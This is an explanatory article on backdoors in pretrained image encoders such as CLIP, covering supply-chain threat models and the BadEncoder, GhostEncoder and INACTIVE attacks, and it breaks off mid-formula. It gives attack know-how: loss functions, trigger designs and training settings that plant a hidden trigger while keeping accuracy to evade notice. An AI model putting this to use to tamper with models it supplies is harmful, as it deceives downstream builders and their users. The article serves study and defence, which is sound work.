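# Malicious pretrained image encoders released by untrusted providers

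## Pretrained image encoders, their suppliers and backdoors

An image encoder is a neural network that converts a picture into a list of numbers, usually several hundred or a few thousand, called an embedding or feature vector. Two photographs of trucks should get similar embeddings, and a truck and a horse dissimilar ones, so a much simpler program can sort pictures by comparing their embeddings. Companies and research groups pretrain encoders on very large image collections and pass them on to others, who build classifiers, search tools and vision-language models (chatbots that accept pictures) on top of them.

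Anyone who distributes an encoder can tamper with its weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that ordinary pictures get normal embeddings but any picture carrying a certain mark gets the embedding of, say, a stop sign. Systems built on that encoder will then misidentify marked pictures, even if their builders trained them correctly on clean data.

### Why users take encoders from others

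Developers use image encoders trained by others mostly because of cost. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports that one training run of Meta's largest DINOv3 encoder takes 61,440 hours on H100 graphics processors, or about seven years on a single one, and roughly estimates the whole project at 9 million processor hours. Building on the finished encoder takes almost no computing time by comparison. *Rethinking Cross-Generator Image Forgery Detection through DINOv3* (2025) describes a detector of AI-generated pictures that leaves the DINOv3 encoder unchanged and trains only 8,194 numbers on top of it. These are two weights, one per class, for each of the embedding's 4,096 entries, plus two constants. Training took under five minutes on one graphics card.

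An encoder may also pass through several suppliers before it reaches a user. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, wanted a camera-trap classifier that could tell Britain's native red squirrels from invasive greys. Fergus started with DeepFaune, a classifier from a consortium of more than fifty French wildlife partners, which had built it on Meta's DINOv2 encoder. Adapting it to 28 British classes took 48 minutes on one processor, and the result is free to download. A conservation group that installs it depends on Meta, the French consortium and Fergus, but would probably have the resources to repeat only Fergus's step. Developers also have an incentive to keep adopting new weights from upstream. When Fergus applied the same recipe to a newer DeepFaune built on DINOv3, with no new data, species-level accuracy rose from 88.8% to 90.6%.

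Other users never hold the weights at all and rent an encoder through a paid interface that returns embeddings.

### Training an encoder without labels

Most of these encoders are trained by self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images by solving a task whose answers are already in the data.

In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, the puzzle is to match two altered copies of one picture. The program takes a batch of N pictures and makes two copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The encoder turns all 2N copies into embeddings, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns each embedding into a shorter vector z. For two copies i and j of the same picture, the training loss is

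$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses.

Suppose the batch holds a dog and a truck, which makes four copies, and τ is 0.5. One dog copy has similarity 0.9 with the other dog copy and 0.1 and 0.2 with the two truck copies. The fraction is then 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the two dog copies had a similarity of only 0.3, the loss would be 0.91. Over many batches, training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, without using the label "dog". The choice of alterations matters a good deal. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one picture tend to share a colour distribution, which a network could use to match them without representing their content, so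 they also distort the colours. After training, they discard the projection head and keep the encoder.

OpenAI's CLIP learns by matching pictures with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. Each batch of N pairs yields an N × N table of similarities between every picture and every caption. Training raises the N entries for true pairs and lowers the other N² − N. With their batch size of 32,768, each step includes over a billion wrong pairings. The model is trained both to pick the right caption for each picture and to pick the right picture for each caption. The trained encoders map pictures and sentences into one space, where a photograph of a truck lies close to the sentence "a photo of a truck".

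### Three ways to use an encoder

In frozen use, the user leaves the encoder's weights as supplied, runs some labelled pictures through it, and trains a small classifier, called the head, on the resulting embeddings. Chen and colleagues reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, by putting a head with a single linear layer on a frozen SimCLR encoder. Researchers still use frozen encoders. Siméoni and colleagues designed DINOv3 so that one frozen encoder could serve many tasks at once. *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reimplements ten published methods on the same frozen features and concludes that what matters is a simple, well-regularised head.

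Zero-shot use requires no labelled pictures, but it needs a text encoder trained alongside the image encoder, as in CLIP. The user writes one sentence per class ("A photo of a truck.", "A photo of a ship.") and the text encoder embeds each. A new picture gets the class whose sentence has the most similar embedding. Radford and colleagues scored 76.2% on ImageNet this way without using its 1.28 million labelled examples, although the method did poorly on specialised tasks such as recognising German traffic signs and detecting tumours. *TIPSv2* (2026) runs a similar test on its encoder, keeping the weights frozen and assigning each picture to the class with the nearest sentence embedding.

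The third option is full fine-tuning, in which the user continues training all of the encoder's weights on the new task. Radford and colleagues acknowledge, citing earlier studies, that this usually gives better accuracy than a linear head. The user can also fine-tune only part of the encoder. Fergus first trained only a new head, then unfroze the last 4 of the encoder's 24 blocks at a hundredth of the earlier learning rate, because large updates on a small dataset can erase the encoder's useful general features.

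When an encoder is used frozen or zero-shot, every weight the supplier altered reaches the finished system unchanged. Full fine-tuning changes all of the weights, but whether it changes them enough to disable hidden behaviour has to be tested experimentally.

### Backdoors, from classifiers to encoders

The worry about suppliers goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which considered a user who outsources training or downloads a pretrained network from a public repository, and a malicious party who supplies a network with a backdoor. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The paper's best-known trigger was a yellow square the size of a Post-it note. Its backdoored detector of American traffic signs classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs, while its average accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less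 than one percentage point. Here "speed limit" is the target class, the label that the attacker wants images with the trigger to receive.

Gu and colleagues also built a second altered detector, whose backdoor made it misread marked signs of every kind rather than assign them to a single target class. Its accuracy on marked signs was 1.3%. They then retrained its final layers for Swedish signs, as a user who downloaded the network might. The trigger still lowered accuracy, though much less, from 74.9% on unmarked signs to 61.6% on marked ones. They also looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained networks, and found 22 listings with no checksum (a short fingerprint that lets a user verify a downloaded file). Another model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch.

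Unlike a sign classifier, an encoder has no "speed limit" output for an attacker to hijack. It produces only embeddings, and the user's classes may not exist yet. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, solved this with a reference image, an ordinary example of the target class that the attacker might find on the web. They altered the encoder so that any picture with the trigger gets nearly the same embedding as the reference image. A head that labels the reference image "truck" will then very likely label pictures with the trigger "truck" too, no matter who trained the head.

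In *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues measured how drastically a trigger changes a backdoored encoder's embeddings. They computed the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random pictures of assorted objects. For a clean encoder it was 0.22, and adding a trigger to every picture raised it only to 0.29. For a backdoored encoder, the trigger raised it from 0.24 to 0.99, which means that pictures of ships, frogs and aeroplanes all had nearly the same embedding. If that embedding is near the one for "a photo of truck", the trigger also misleads a zero-shot classifier, which has no trained head to inspect.

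### Measuring success

The attacker has two aims, which must be measured separately. The first is to have marked pictures classified as the target class. The second is to leave the labels of unmarked pictures unchanged by the backdoor, because a user who notices poor accuracy will discard the encoder.

A hypothetical test set has 1,000 pictures, 100 from each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is "truck". An evaluator trains one classification head on a clean encoder and another on its backdoored version, then tests both with and without the trigger.

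| Measure | Encoder | Test pictures | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | Clean | 1,000 unmarked | 800 correct, 80% |
| Backdoored accuracy | Backdoored | 1,000 unmarked | 796 correct, 79.6% |
| Baseline rate | Clean | 1,000 with trigger | 110 labelled "truck", 11% |
| Attack success rate | Backdoored | 1,000 with trigger | 980 labelled "truck", 98% |
| Flip rate | Backdoored | 900 non-trucks, with and without trigger | 865 change to "truck", 96.1% |

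Some pictures would be labelled "truck" even without the attack, because they show trucks or because the head makes mistakes. The backdoor's effect is the increase over this baseline rate. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the trigger sent 99.73% of pictures to the target class on STL10, a ten-class set of animals and vehicles, against a baseline of 10.38%. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits, the success rate was 99.14%, but the baseline was 37.53% because the target digit was the most common one. A success rate of 45% would therefore be about 35 percentage points above the baseline on STL10, but only about 7 points above it on SVHN.

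The flip rate is stricter. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) measure it as the share of pictures outside the target class whose predicted label changes to the target when the trigger is added. In the table, 880 of the 900 non-trucks are labelled "truck" with the trigger, but 15 of them already had that label without it, so the flip rate is 865 out of 900.

The two rates can differ greatly when a task has few classes. Jin and colleagues tested an older attack, Latent Backdoor, on tissue images labelled "tumor" or "no tumor", with "no tumor" as the target. Its conventional success rate was 57.02%, but its flip rate was only 1.89%. The trigger had almost no effect, and most of the measured success came from images that would have been labelled "no tumor" anyway. Success rates for two-class tasks therefore mean little without a baseline or a flip rate.

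### The supplier as attacker

Jia and colleagues describe two possible attackers. One is the original provider, who pretrains an encoder, plants a backdoor in it and shares it with customers. The other is a third party who takes a clean encoder from an honest provider, adds a backdoor and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. The third party avoids the enormous cost of pretraining but may not have the original training images, in which case it must insert the backdoor using other unlabelled images, called the shadow dataset. The original provider can reuse its own training images.

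Either way, the attacker has complete control of the weights until release and none afterwards. The attacker cannot see the user's labelled data or interfere with the training of the head. The attacker therefore has to guess what users will build, since a reference image of a stop sign is of no use against a skin lesion classifier. For the backdoor to take effect, someone must also give the finished system an image containing the trigger.

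More recent attacks keep most of this arrangement. Like BadEncoder, *DSBA* (2026) explicitly applies only to customers who take their encoder from an untrusted source. In Jin and colleagues' attack, the victim fine-tunes the whole network, which makes the attack harder, but the attacker has a small labelled dataset for the same kind of task, which makes it easier. In their example, an attacker targeting a pneumonia detector might collect some public chest X-rays.

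Poisoning the pretraining data is a different attack from releasing a malicious encoder, although Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rightly list both in *BackdoorIDS* as ways for a bad encoder to reach a user. A poisoner plants doctored pictures where an encoder's trainer will collect them, typically on the open web, so the trainer is a victim along with everyone downstream. The poisoner cannot set the training objective or test the result before release, but benefits from an honest supplier's reputation, which a malicious supplier lacks. Poisoning does not always involve a trigger. The attack in *PoisonedEncoder* (2022) makes downstream classifiers mislabel particular unmarked pictures that the attacker picked in advance. The paper tests five defences, four of which operate before or during pretraining. An honest trainer could use these four, though they reduce accuracy somewhat or require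 clean data, but they do not protect a user whose supplier is the attacker.

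## How the BadEncoder attack changes an encoder's weights

BadEncoder, which Jia and colleagues presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2022, adds a backdoor to a clean encoder by training it further. The attacker adjusts the encoder's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is low when the encoder has the backdoor and otherwise behaves as before.

### The three losses

Let f be the clean encoder and f′ the copy that the attacker alters, so that f(x) and f′(x) are the two encoders' embeddings of the same image x. D is the attacker's shadow dataset of |D| unlabelled images, r the reference image and e the trigger. The expression x ⊕ e stands for image x with the trigger pasted on, and s is a similarity measure, in practice cosine similarity. With one target class and one reference image, the attacker solves

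$$\min_{f'} \; L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$$

where

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x\oplus e),\, f'(r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -\,s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

With several targets or reference images, L0 and L1 become averages over them. The positive numbers λ1 and λ2 weight the second and third terms, and Jia and colleagues set both to 1 by default. Because of the minus signs, greater similarity means a lower loss. Each term lies between −1 and 1, so the total cannot fall below −3 with the default weights.

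Minimizing the loss term L0 creates the backdoor. L0 falls as the embeddings of images with the trigger get closer to the embedding of the reference image, whatever the triggered images show.

Both embeddings in L0 come from the altered encoder, so training can lower L0 either by moving the triggered images towards the reference or by moving the reference towards the triggered images. The second may be useless to the attacker, since the reference could end up with an embedding that no head would label "truck". L1 guards against this by keeping the reference's embedding close to the one it had in the clean encoder.

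L2 does the same for ordinary images, to keep the encoder accurate. It penalises any change in the direction of a clean embedding, which protects both zero-shot users and those who train a head. Jia and colleagues justify L2 with the zero-shot case. The attack leaves the text encoder unchanged, so any shift in the image embeddings can spoil their match with the class sentences. A trained head can adapt to some shifts. If the attack applied the same rotation to every embedding, a user could train the head on the rotated embeddings and lose no accuracy, but a zero-shot classifier would fail.

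L0 and L2 are in some tension. The images x and x ⊕ e differ only by the trigger, yet the first should keep its embedding and the second should get a completely different one. The encoder must therefore become very sensitive to the trigger, but self-supervised learning reduces some kinds of sensitivity by training an encoder to give altered copies of a picture similar embeddings. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports that imperceptible triggers designed for ordinary classifiers work less well on self-supervised models, and attributes this to an overlap between triggered images and the altered copies used in training. It proposes optimising a trigger to stay invisible without resembling those alterations. A solid white square in one corner is a cruder way to avoid this overlap, since cropping, blurring and colour distortion do not normally produce one.

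*Assimilation Matters* (2025), a later study of backdoors in the text encoders of models such as CLIP, describes a similar general objective, which is to align triggered inputs with a chosen target while preserving the alignment of clean inputs. Its formula takes the target embedding from the original encoder, so the embedding stays fixed during training. In BadEncoder the target embedding can change during training, so the attack needs L1 to limit that change.

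### From the losses to new weights

The attacker starts with f′ as an exact copy of f. At each step, a program draws a batch of shadow images, pastes the trigger onto a copy of each, and computes the three losses. It then calculates the gradient, the direction of weight change that would raise the total loss fastest, and moves the weights of f′ a small distance in the opposite direction. The clean encoder f stays fixed throughout to preserve the original embeddings for comparison.

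At the first step, f′ and f produce the same embedding for every image, so L2 is already at its minimum of −1. L1 is only close to its minimum, because Jia and colleagues randomly alter the reference image in each batch when computing it. Nearly all of the initial change therefore comes from L0. The other two terms begin to matter once the weights have changed and the embeddings of ordinary images start to differ from those f produces.

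In the default experiment, Jia and colleagues attacked a ResNet18, a fairly small standard network that they had first trained with SimCLR on 32 × 32 pixel images. The trigger is a 10 × 10 white square, which covers about a tenth of the image. They ran 200 passes over 50,000 shadow images in batches of 256, or roughly 39,000 weight updates. Half as many passes worked equally well. For OpenAI's much larger CLIP encoder, they kept the 200 passes but lowered the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, from one thousandth to one millionth. The attacker could also optimise the trigger's position and colours together with the weights, but Jia and colleagues didn't do this because the plain square already worked.

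### Why the attack works on a head the attacker never sees

The losses depend only on embeddings, but the attacker's goal is to control the predicted labels. A linear head shows most simply how the two are linked. It gives each class c a score w_c · z + b_c for an embedding z and picks the class with the highest score. The user's training determines the list of weights w_c and the constant b_c.

Write z_r for the altered encoder's embedding of the reference image, and suppose the user's head correctly assigns it to the target class t. Its margin over another class j is the difference between the two scores:

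$$m_j = (w_t - w_j)\cdot z_r + b_t - b_j > 0$$

Now take an image with the trigger whose embedding z lies within distance ε of z_r. Moving from z_r to z changes the margin by (w_t − w_j) · (z − z_r). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change cannot be larger than ε times the length of w_t − w_j. The triggered image therefore gets the target label whenever

$$m_j > \varepsilon\,\lVert w_t - w_j\rVert \quad \text{for every other class } j$$

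This holds even if the attacker knows none of the weights. The content of the triggered image does not matter either, because the head receives only the embedding.

The inequality comes from research on protecting classifiers. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a lower bound on how far an input must be altered before its label can change. For linear classifiers the bound is exact, and the smallest value of m_j / ‖w_t − w_j‖ over the other classes is the distance to the nearest decision boundary. A large distance is desirable in that setting because it makes the label harder to change, but in BadEncoder it means that there is a large region around the reference image in which every triggered picture gets the attacker's label.

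The attacker's training determines ε, and the user's training largely determines the margins. Users generally want large margins, and Hein and Andriushchenko point out that minimising cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, pushes the score differences to be as large as possible. Larger scores alone do not help the attacker, because doubling every weight and constant in the head doubles both sides of the inequality and leaves the boundary where it was. A reference image that lies far from the boundary does help, and a typical, easily recognised example of its class probably will.

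This argument uses distance, but the losses use cosine similarity. The two are equivalent for embeddings of length 1, since the squared distance equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of about 0.14. If the embeddings aren't normalised, two of them can point the same way and still be far apart because one is longer. A linear head without constant terms would still give both the same label, since stretching an embedding multiplies all its scores by the same factor. With constant terms or hidden layers, the length can affect the label, and L0 does not constrain it.

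### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates and a user's head classifies images as "truck" or "other". The first coordinate is the truck score and the second is the "other" score. The margin is the first minus the second, and the head predicts "truck" when the margin is positive. The three embeddings below all have length 1, up to rounding.

| Image | Embedding | First minus second | Label |
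| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference (a truck) | (0.90, 0.436) | 0.464 | truck |
| Clean image (a ship) | (0.10, 0.995) | −0.895 | other |
| The same ship with the trigger | (0.88, 0.475) | 0.405 | truck |

The ship with the trigger lies 0.044 from the reference. The two weight vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their difference has length √2, or about 1.414, and the margin can shrink by at most 0.044 × 1.414 = 0.062. The margin at the reference is 0.464, so the classifier is certain to label the ship "truck". Any embedding within 0.464 / 1.414 = 0.328 of the reference would get that label, and the ship with the trigger is more than seven times closer than that. The ship without the trigger is still labelled correctly.

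If the reference instead falls on the wrong side of the boundary, at (0.436, 0.90), perhaps because the photograph shows a truck from an odd angle, its margin is −0.464 and the head labels it "other". The attack then fails even if the attacker gives the triggered ship exactly the same embedding, with a similarity of 1 and L0 at its minimum, because the head labels the triggered ship "other" as well. Two of the three truck photographs that Jia and colleagues tried failed because the head misclassified them, with success rates of 11.64% and 0.23%.

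The example also shows what can go wrong without L1. Suppose the reference starts at (0.90, 0.436), and training moves it and the triggered ship towards each other until they meet halfway, at about (0.573, 0.820). L0 is again perfect, but the margin there is −0.247, so both images get the label "other". L1 would penalize this solution because the reference's similarity to its original embedding has dropped from 1 to 0.87.

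### Heads with hidden layers

If the head has hidden layers, no fixed pair of weight vectors describes the boundary between two classes. Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem handles this by replacing ‖w_t − w_j‖ with a local quantity. Writing g_c for the head's score for class c, it guarantees that the label stays the same within distance

$$\alpha = \max_{R>0}\,\min\left\{\min_{j\neq t}\frac{g_t(z_r)-g_j(z_r)}{\max_{y\in B(z_r,R)}\lVert\nabla g_t(y)-\nabla g_j(y)\rVert},\; R\right\}$$

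where B(z_r, R) is the ball of radius R around the reference embedding. The denominator is the fastest rate at which the target's lead over class j can change anywhere in that ball. The guarantee cannot extend beyond R, because the head may change more abruptly outside the ball. A triggered image within α of the reference gets its label, as before, but now the safe distance depends on how sharply the head's scores vary nearby.

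The theorem assumes that the scores vary smoothly, but many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use the fact that such a network divides its input space into flat-sided regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The margin argument then applies within the reference's own region, using that region's weights, and guarantees the label up to the decision boundary or the edge of the region, whichever is nearer. Croce et al. found that the regions in normally trained networks were too small for meaningful guarantees. The label may well persist far past the edge, but this calculation cannot prove it. With a nonlinear head, triggered images close enough to a correctly classified reference will therefore share its label,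 but an attacker who cannot inspect the head does not know how close they must be.

Experiments suggest that the attack usually achieves the required closeness. All the trained heads in Jia and colleagues' experiments had two hidden layers, and they still assigned nearly every triggered image to the target class. When the researchers varied the head but kept the attack the same, the success rate was 99.73% with hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons and 99.90% with two smaller designs. The head's training settings made more difference. A learning rate ten times the default lowered the success rate to 93.96%, while accuracy on unmarked images rose slightly. The learning rate did not affect the encoder's output for triggered images, so the six-point drop presumably came from where the new head drew its boundaries.

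The same reasoning can also give a lower bound on the success rate. *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that poisons a classifier's training data instead of altering an encoder. This attack has no reference image, so the paper measures distances from the average embedding of triggered images. If a share 1 − δ of triggered images lies within radius ρ of that average, and the average has a margin greater than 2Lρ, then the success rate is at least 1 − δ. L limits how fast any one class score can change. The factor of 2 allows for the worst case, in which the target class's score falls while another class's score rises.

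They do not estimate L for their networks, so the inequality explains their results without predicting exact figures. To test the underlying idea, they trained a classifier with one trigger and attacked it with unseen random variants of that trigger, which succeeded 75.0% of the time. Success rose to 93.5% when they kept only variants whose embeddings, on the attacker's substitute model, stayed close to those of the original trigger. This supports the view that closeness between embeddings causes the label to carry over, even in a different kind of attack.

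### Removing one loss at a time

If this account of BadEncoder is right, removing any of the three losses should damage the attack in a particular way. Jia and colleagues tested this on their default encoder, with heads trained on the ten-class STL10 dataset and "truck" as the target. The first row gives the clean encoder's results for comparison.

| Encoder | Accuracy on unmarked images | Images with trigger labelled "truck" |
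| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, no attack | 76.14% | 10.38% |
| All three losses | 76.18% | 99.73% |
| Without L0 | 76.48% | 9.48% |
| Without L1 | 75.85% | 59.15% |
| Without L2 | 50.08% | 9.09% |

Without L0, the clean encoder already minimises the two remaining losses, so training changes it very little and the trigger has no more effect than it did before the attack.

Without L2, accuracy drops by 26 percentage points. An encoder that gave every picture the reference's original embedding would minimize both L0 and L1, but it would be useless because a head would receive the same input for every picture. Training evidently moved the encoder partway towards this solution, though its 50% accuracy is still well above the 10% expected from guessing.

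The backdoor also fails without L2, even though L0 still draws triggered images towards the reference and L1 still holds the reference near its original place. The user trains the classification head on the altered encoder's embeddings of ordinary pictures. When L2 is missing, those embeddings move, so the head's decision boundaries move too, and the reference can end up on the wrong side of one even if it stays where it was. Jia and colleagues report that the head did misclassify the reference image in this case, as in the two-dimensional example. As well as hiding the attack, L2 therefore helps keep the reference classified as a truck.

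The 59.15% success rate without L1 fits this account less well. If all triggered images had nearly the same embedding as the reference, almost all of them should share its label, and the success rate should be close to either 100% or 0%. The intermediate rate suggests that their embeddings were spread across a boundary between labels. The reference's embedding may have drifted towards that boundary but not far past it, because L2 holds the embeddings of ordinary photographs in place and the reference is an ordinary photograph. Jia and colleagues do not offer an explanation, and checking this one would require the reference's margin in that run. The test also covers only one encoder and one downstream task, with no measure of how much the results vary between runs. This hardly matters for the drops of about 90 points, but it leaves the exact size of L1's contribution uncertain.

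Jia and colleagues also varied λ1 and λ2, the coefficients of L1 and L2. Once both were above some threshold, the attack succeeded and accuracy held up. Raising λ1 as far as 10 did no harm, but the attack became less successful when λ2 exceeded about 1. They attribute the difference to the number of images involved. L1 fixes the embedding of a single image, which leaves the encoder's weights free to change in many other ways, whereas L2 constrains the embeddings of 50,000 images and so conflicts more directly with the changes that L0 requires.

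## Experiments on encoders used without retraining

An older attack, Latent Backdoor, passed a backdoor from a pretrained classifier to new classifiers built on its frozen layers, but the attacker needed a large labelled dataset for the victim's task. In 2021, Jia and colleagues tested whether an attacker using BadEncoder could do the same through an encoder trained without labels, with only unlabelled pictures and a reference image. They kept the encoder frozen in all their tests.

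### BadEncoder's controlled tests

Jia and colleagues pretrained one ResNet18 encoder on CIFAR10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and another on STL10, which has similar classes and 100,000 extra unlabelled pictures. They made several backdoored copies of each encoder, each targeting one class in another dataset. They then trained heads on that dataset's labelled pictures. The target classes were "airplane" for CIFAR10, "truck" for STL10, "priority sign" for GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 categories) and "one" for SVHN (house-number digits). All pictures were 32 × 32 pixels, and the trigger was the 10 × 10 white square.

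| Encoder pretrained on | Head trained on | Baseline rate | Success rate | Accuracy, clean encoder | Accuracy, backdoored encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR10 | GTSRB | 2.79% | 98.64% | 81.84% | 82.27% |
| CIFAR10 | SVHN | 37.53% | 99.14% | 58.50% | 69.32% |
| CIFAR10 | STL10 | 10.38% | 99.73% | 76.14% | 76.18% |
| STL10 | GTSRB | 1.67% | 95.04% | 76.12% | 76.63% |
| STL10 | SVHN | 46.11% | 97.64% | 55.35% | 65.59% |
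| STL10 | CIFAR10 | 12.30% | 98.51% | 86.77% | 86.55% |

The traffic-sign results are the most impressive. The 43-label classification head almost never labels a marked picture "priority sign" when the encoder is clean, but does so more than 95% of the time when the encoder is backdoored.

Jia and colleagues also trained heads on datasets that a given backdoor did not target. Except on SVHN, accuracy on images without the trigger changed by at most 0.71 points, so a user who checked only accuracy would not notice the backdoor.

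On SVHN, accuracy rose by 8.5 to 10.8 points in every combination. Many SVHN pictures have distracting digits beside the one that counts, and Jia and colleagues guess that the extra training happened to give the encoder better features for such pictures. Another of their runs loosely fits this guess. With a fifth as many shadow images, and so about a fifth as many weight updates, accuracy reached 62.32% instead of 69.32%. That links the gain to the amount of extra training but doesn't explain why digits benefit and traffic signs don't. Strictly speaking, the attack fails to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged on SVHN, although the change is an improvement.

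The success rates in the table all assume a reference image that the user's head labels correctly.

A partial rerun suggests the results are less dependable than they appear in the table. In *GhostEncoder*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2023) ran BadEncoder as a comparison for their own attack. With an STL10 encoder, its success rate was 94.35% on CIFAR10 and 88.36% on GTSRB, somewhat below the original figures, but only 23.37% on SVHN, where Jia and colleagues had reported 97.64%. The SVHN baseline was 34.48%, so pictures with the trigger got the target label less often with the backdoor than without it. Wang, Yin and colleagues do not comment on this. A head that misclassified the reference digit could cause it, since the trigger would then pull pictures towards a label other than the target. For the CIFAR10 encoder, their success rates match the original ones to two decimal places, so these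 are probably not new measurements.

Jia and colleagues also compared BadEncoder with Latent Backdoor, which reached at most 24.16% while BadEncoder stayed above 98%. The comparison is unfair to Latent Backdoor, which had only one image of the target class in this test.

### Google's and OpenAI's encoders

Small encoders trained for experiments may be easier to corrupt than the ones people download. Jia and colleagues therefore altered copies of two released encoders: Google's SimCLR encoder, trained on ImageNet, and the image encoder of OpenAI's CLIP. Both take pictures of 224 × 224 pixels. The trigger was a white square of 50 × 50 pixels, which covered about 5% of the picture, compared with 10% in the smaller tests.

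For Google's encoder, the shadow dataset was a random 1% of ImageNet's training pictures, or roughly 12,800. OpenAI had not released CLIP's training data, so Jia and colleagues used the 50,000 CIFAR10 training pictures instead. CLIP's own training set was 8,000 times larger and came from a different source.

| Encoder and use | Task | Baseline rate | Success rate | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, backdoored |
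| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, trained head | GTSRB | 5.47% | 98.93% | 76.53% | 78.42% |
| Google, trained head | STL10 | 10.24% | 99.99% | 95.66% | 95.68% |
| Google, trained head | SVHN | 32.28% | 99.93% | 72.55% | 73.77% |
| CLIP, trained head | GTSRB | 5.37% | 99.33% | 82.36% | 82.14% |
| CLIP, trained head | STL10 | 10.00% | 99.81% | 97.09% | 96.69% |
| CLIP, trained head | SVHN | 20.79% | 99.99% | 70.60% | 70.27% |
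| CLIP, zero-shot | GTSRB | 1.96% | 99.82% | 29.83% | 29.84% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | STL10 | 10.08% | 99.96% | 94.60% | 92.80% |
| CLIP, zero-shot | SVHN | 53.55% | 100.00% | 11.73% | 11.16% |

With trained heads, the attack worked at least as well as on the small encoders. The odd gain on SVHN shrank to 1.2 points for Google's encoder and disappeared for CLIP, so it is probably due more to the weak features of the small encoders than to backdoors in general.

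The three zero-shot results deserve very different weights. The 100% attack success rate on SVHN is the least informative figure in the table. Before any attack, the classifier was right 11.73% of the time, barely better than guessing among ten digits, and it already labelled 53.55% of marked pictures "zero", the target. The backdoor added the other 46 points or so, but nobody would have used such an inaccurate classifier. On traffic signs, the backdoor clearly caused the attack's success, since the baseline was under 2%, but a classifier that misreads seven signs in ten is hardly a realistic victim either.

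On STL10, the classifier labeled 99.96% of pictures containing the trigger as "truck". The attack also lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points, from 94.60% to 92.8%, increasing errors by a third. A trained head on CLIP lost only 0.4 points on the same dataset. A trained head, unlike fixed class sentences, can adapt to small shifts in the embeddings.

### GhostEncoder's hidden message

A white square is easy to see, but the attack succeeds less often if the square is too small. With the CIFAR10 encoder, Jia and colleagues needed at least 3 × 3 pixels for a high success rate on SVHN, 5 × 5 on STL10 and the full 10 × 10 on GTSRB. If a person might look at the image before it is classified, the attacker would prefer a trigger without a visible shape.

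GhostEncoder uses a trigger based on steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures. Wang and colleagues train two networks together. The first takes a picture and a fixed string of text, and produces a faint pattern to add to the picture. The second is trained to recover the string from the result. Training also penalises visible changes to the picture. Because the first network fits the pattern to each picture, the added pixels vary, although the hidden string is always the same. They then alter the encoder with BadEncoder's three losses, using these pictures in place of the ones with a square.

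Only one of the six combinations fits their description of a high success rate with no loss of accuracy. With a CIFAR10 encoder and a head trained on STL10, the success rate was 96.57% and accuracy hardly changed. On GTSRB, the same encoder had a success rate of 65.19%, and accuracy on unmarked signs fell from 81.84% to 64.92%, a loss that many users would notice. On SVHN, the success rate was 24.41% against a baseline of 20.98%, so the trigger had almost no effect.

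Wang and colleagues also trained a stronger hiding network for STL10 and weaker ones for GTSRB and SVHN, because the best strength depended on how closely the user's pictures resembled the pretraining pictures. The attacker must therefore tune the trigger to the user's task. To show that the trigger is invisible, they give example pictures but no measurements or tests with human viewers.

### A trigger designed around the encoder's training

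*Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* first measures how weak hidden triggers are on encoders. In the six combinations of the BadEncoder tests, it replaces the white square with triggers from earlier work on classifiers and encoders. On average, slight warping of the picture succeeded 10.93% of the time, two Instagram colour filters 25.90% and 21.46%, and a faint pattern called CTRL 29.32%.

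The paper supports its explanation, that such triggers overlap with the alterations used in pretraining, with a proof. If an encoder gives identical embeddings to all altered copies of a picture, no alteration from that family can serve as a trigger. The proof holds only for the encoder before the attack, which is narrower than its wording suggests. The attacker then changes the weights, and the proof does not rule out that this further training makes the encoder sensitive to the trigger again. CTRL reached 97.95% in one combination, a CIFAR10 encoder with a traffic-sign head, so the overlap seems to hinder these attacks without always preventing them.

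The paper's own attack, INACTIVE, trains a small image-to-image network, the injector, to add the trigger. The injector minimises

$$L_{\text{injector}} = L_{\text{stealthy}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{disentangle}} + \beta\, L_{\text{alignment}}$$

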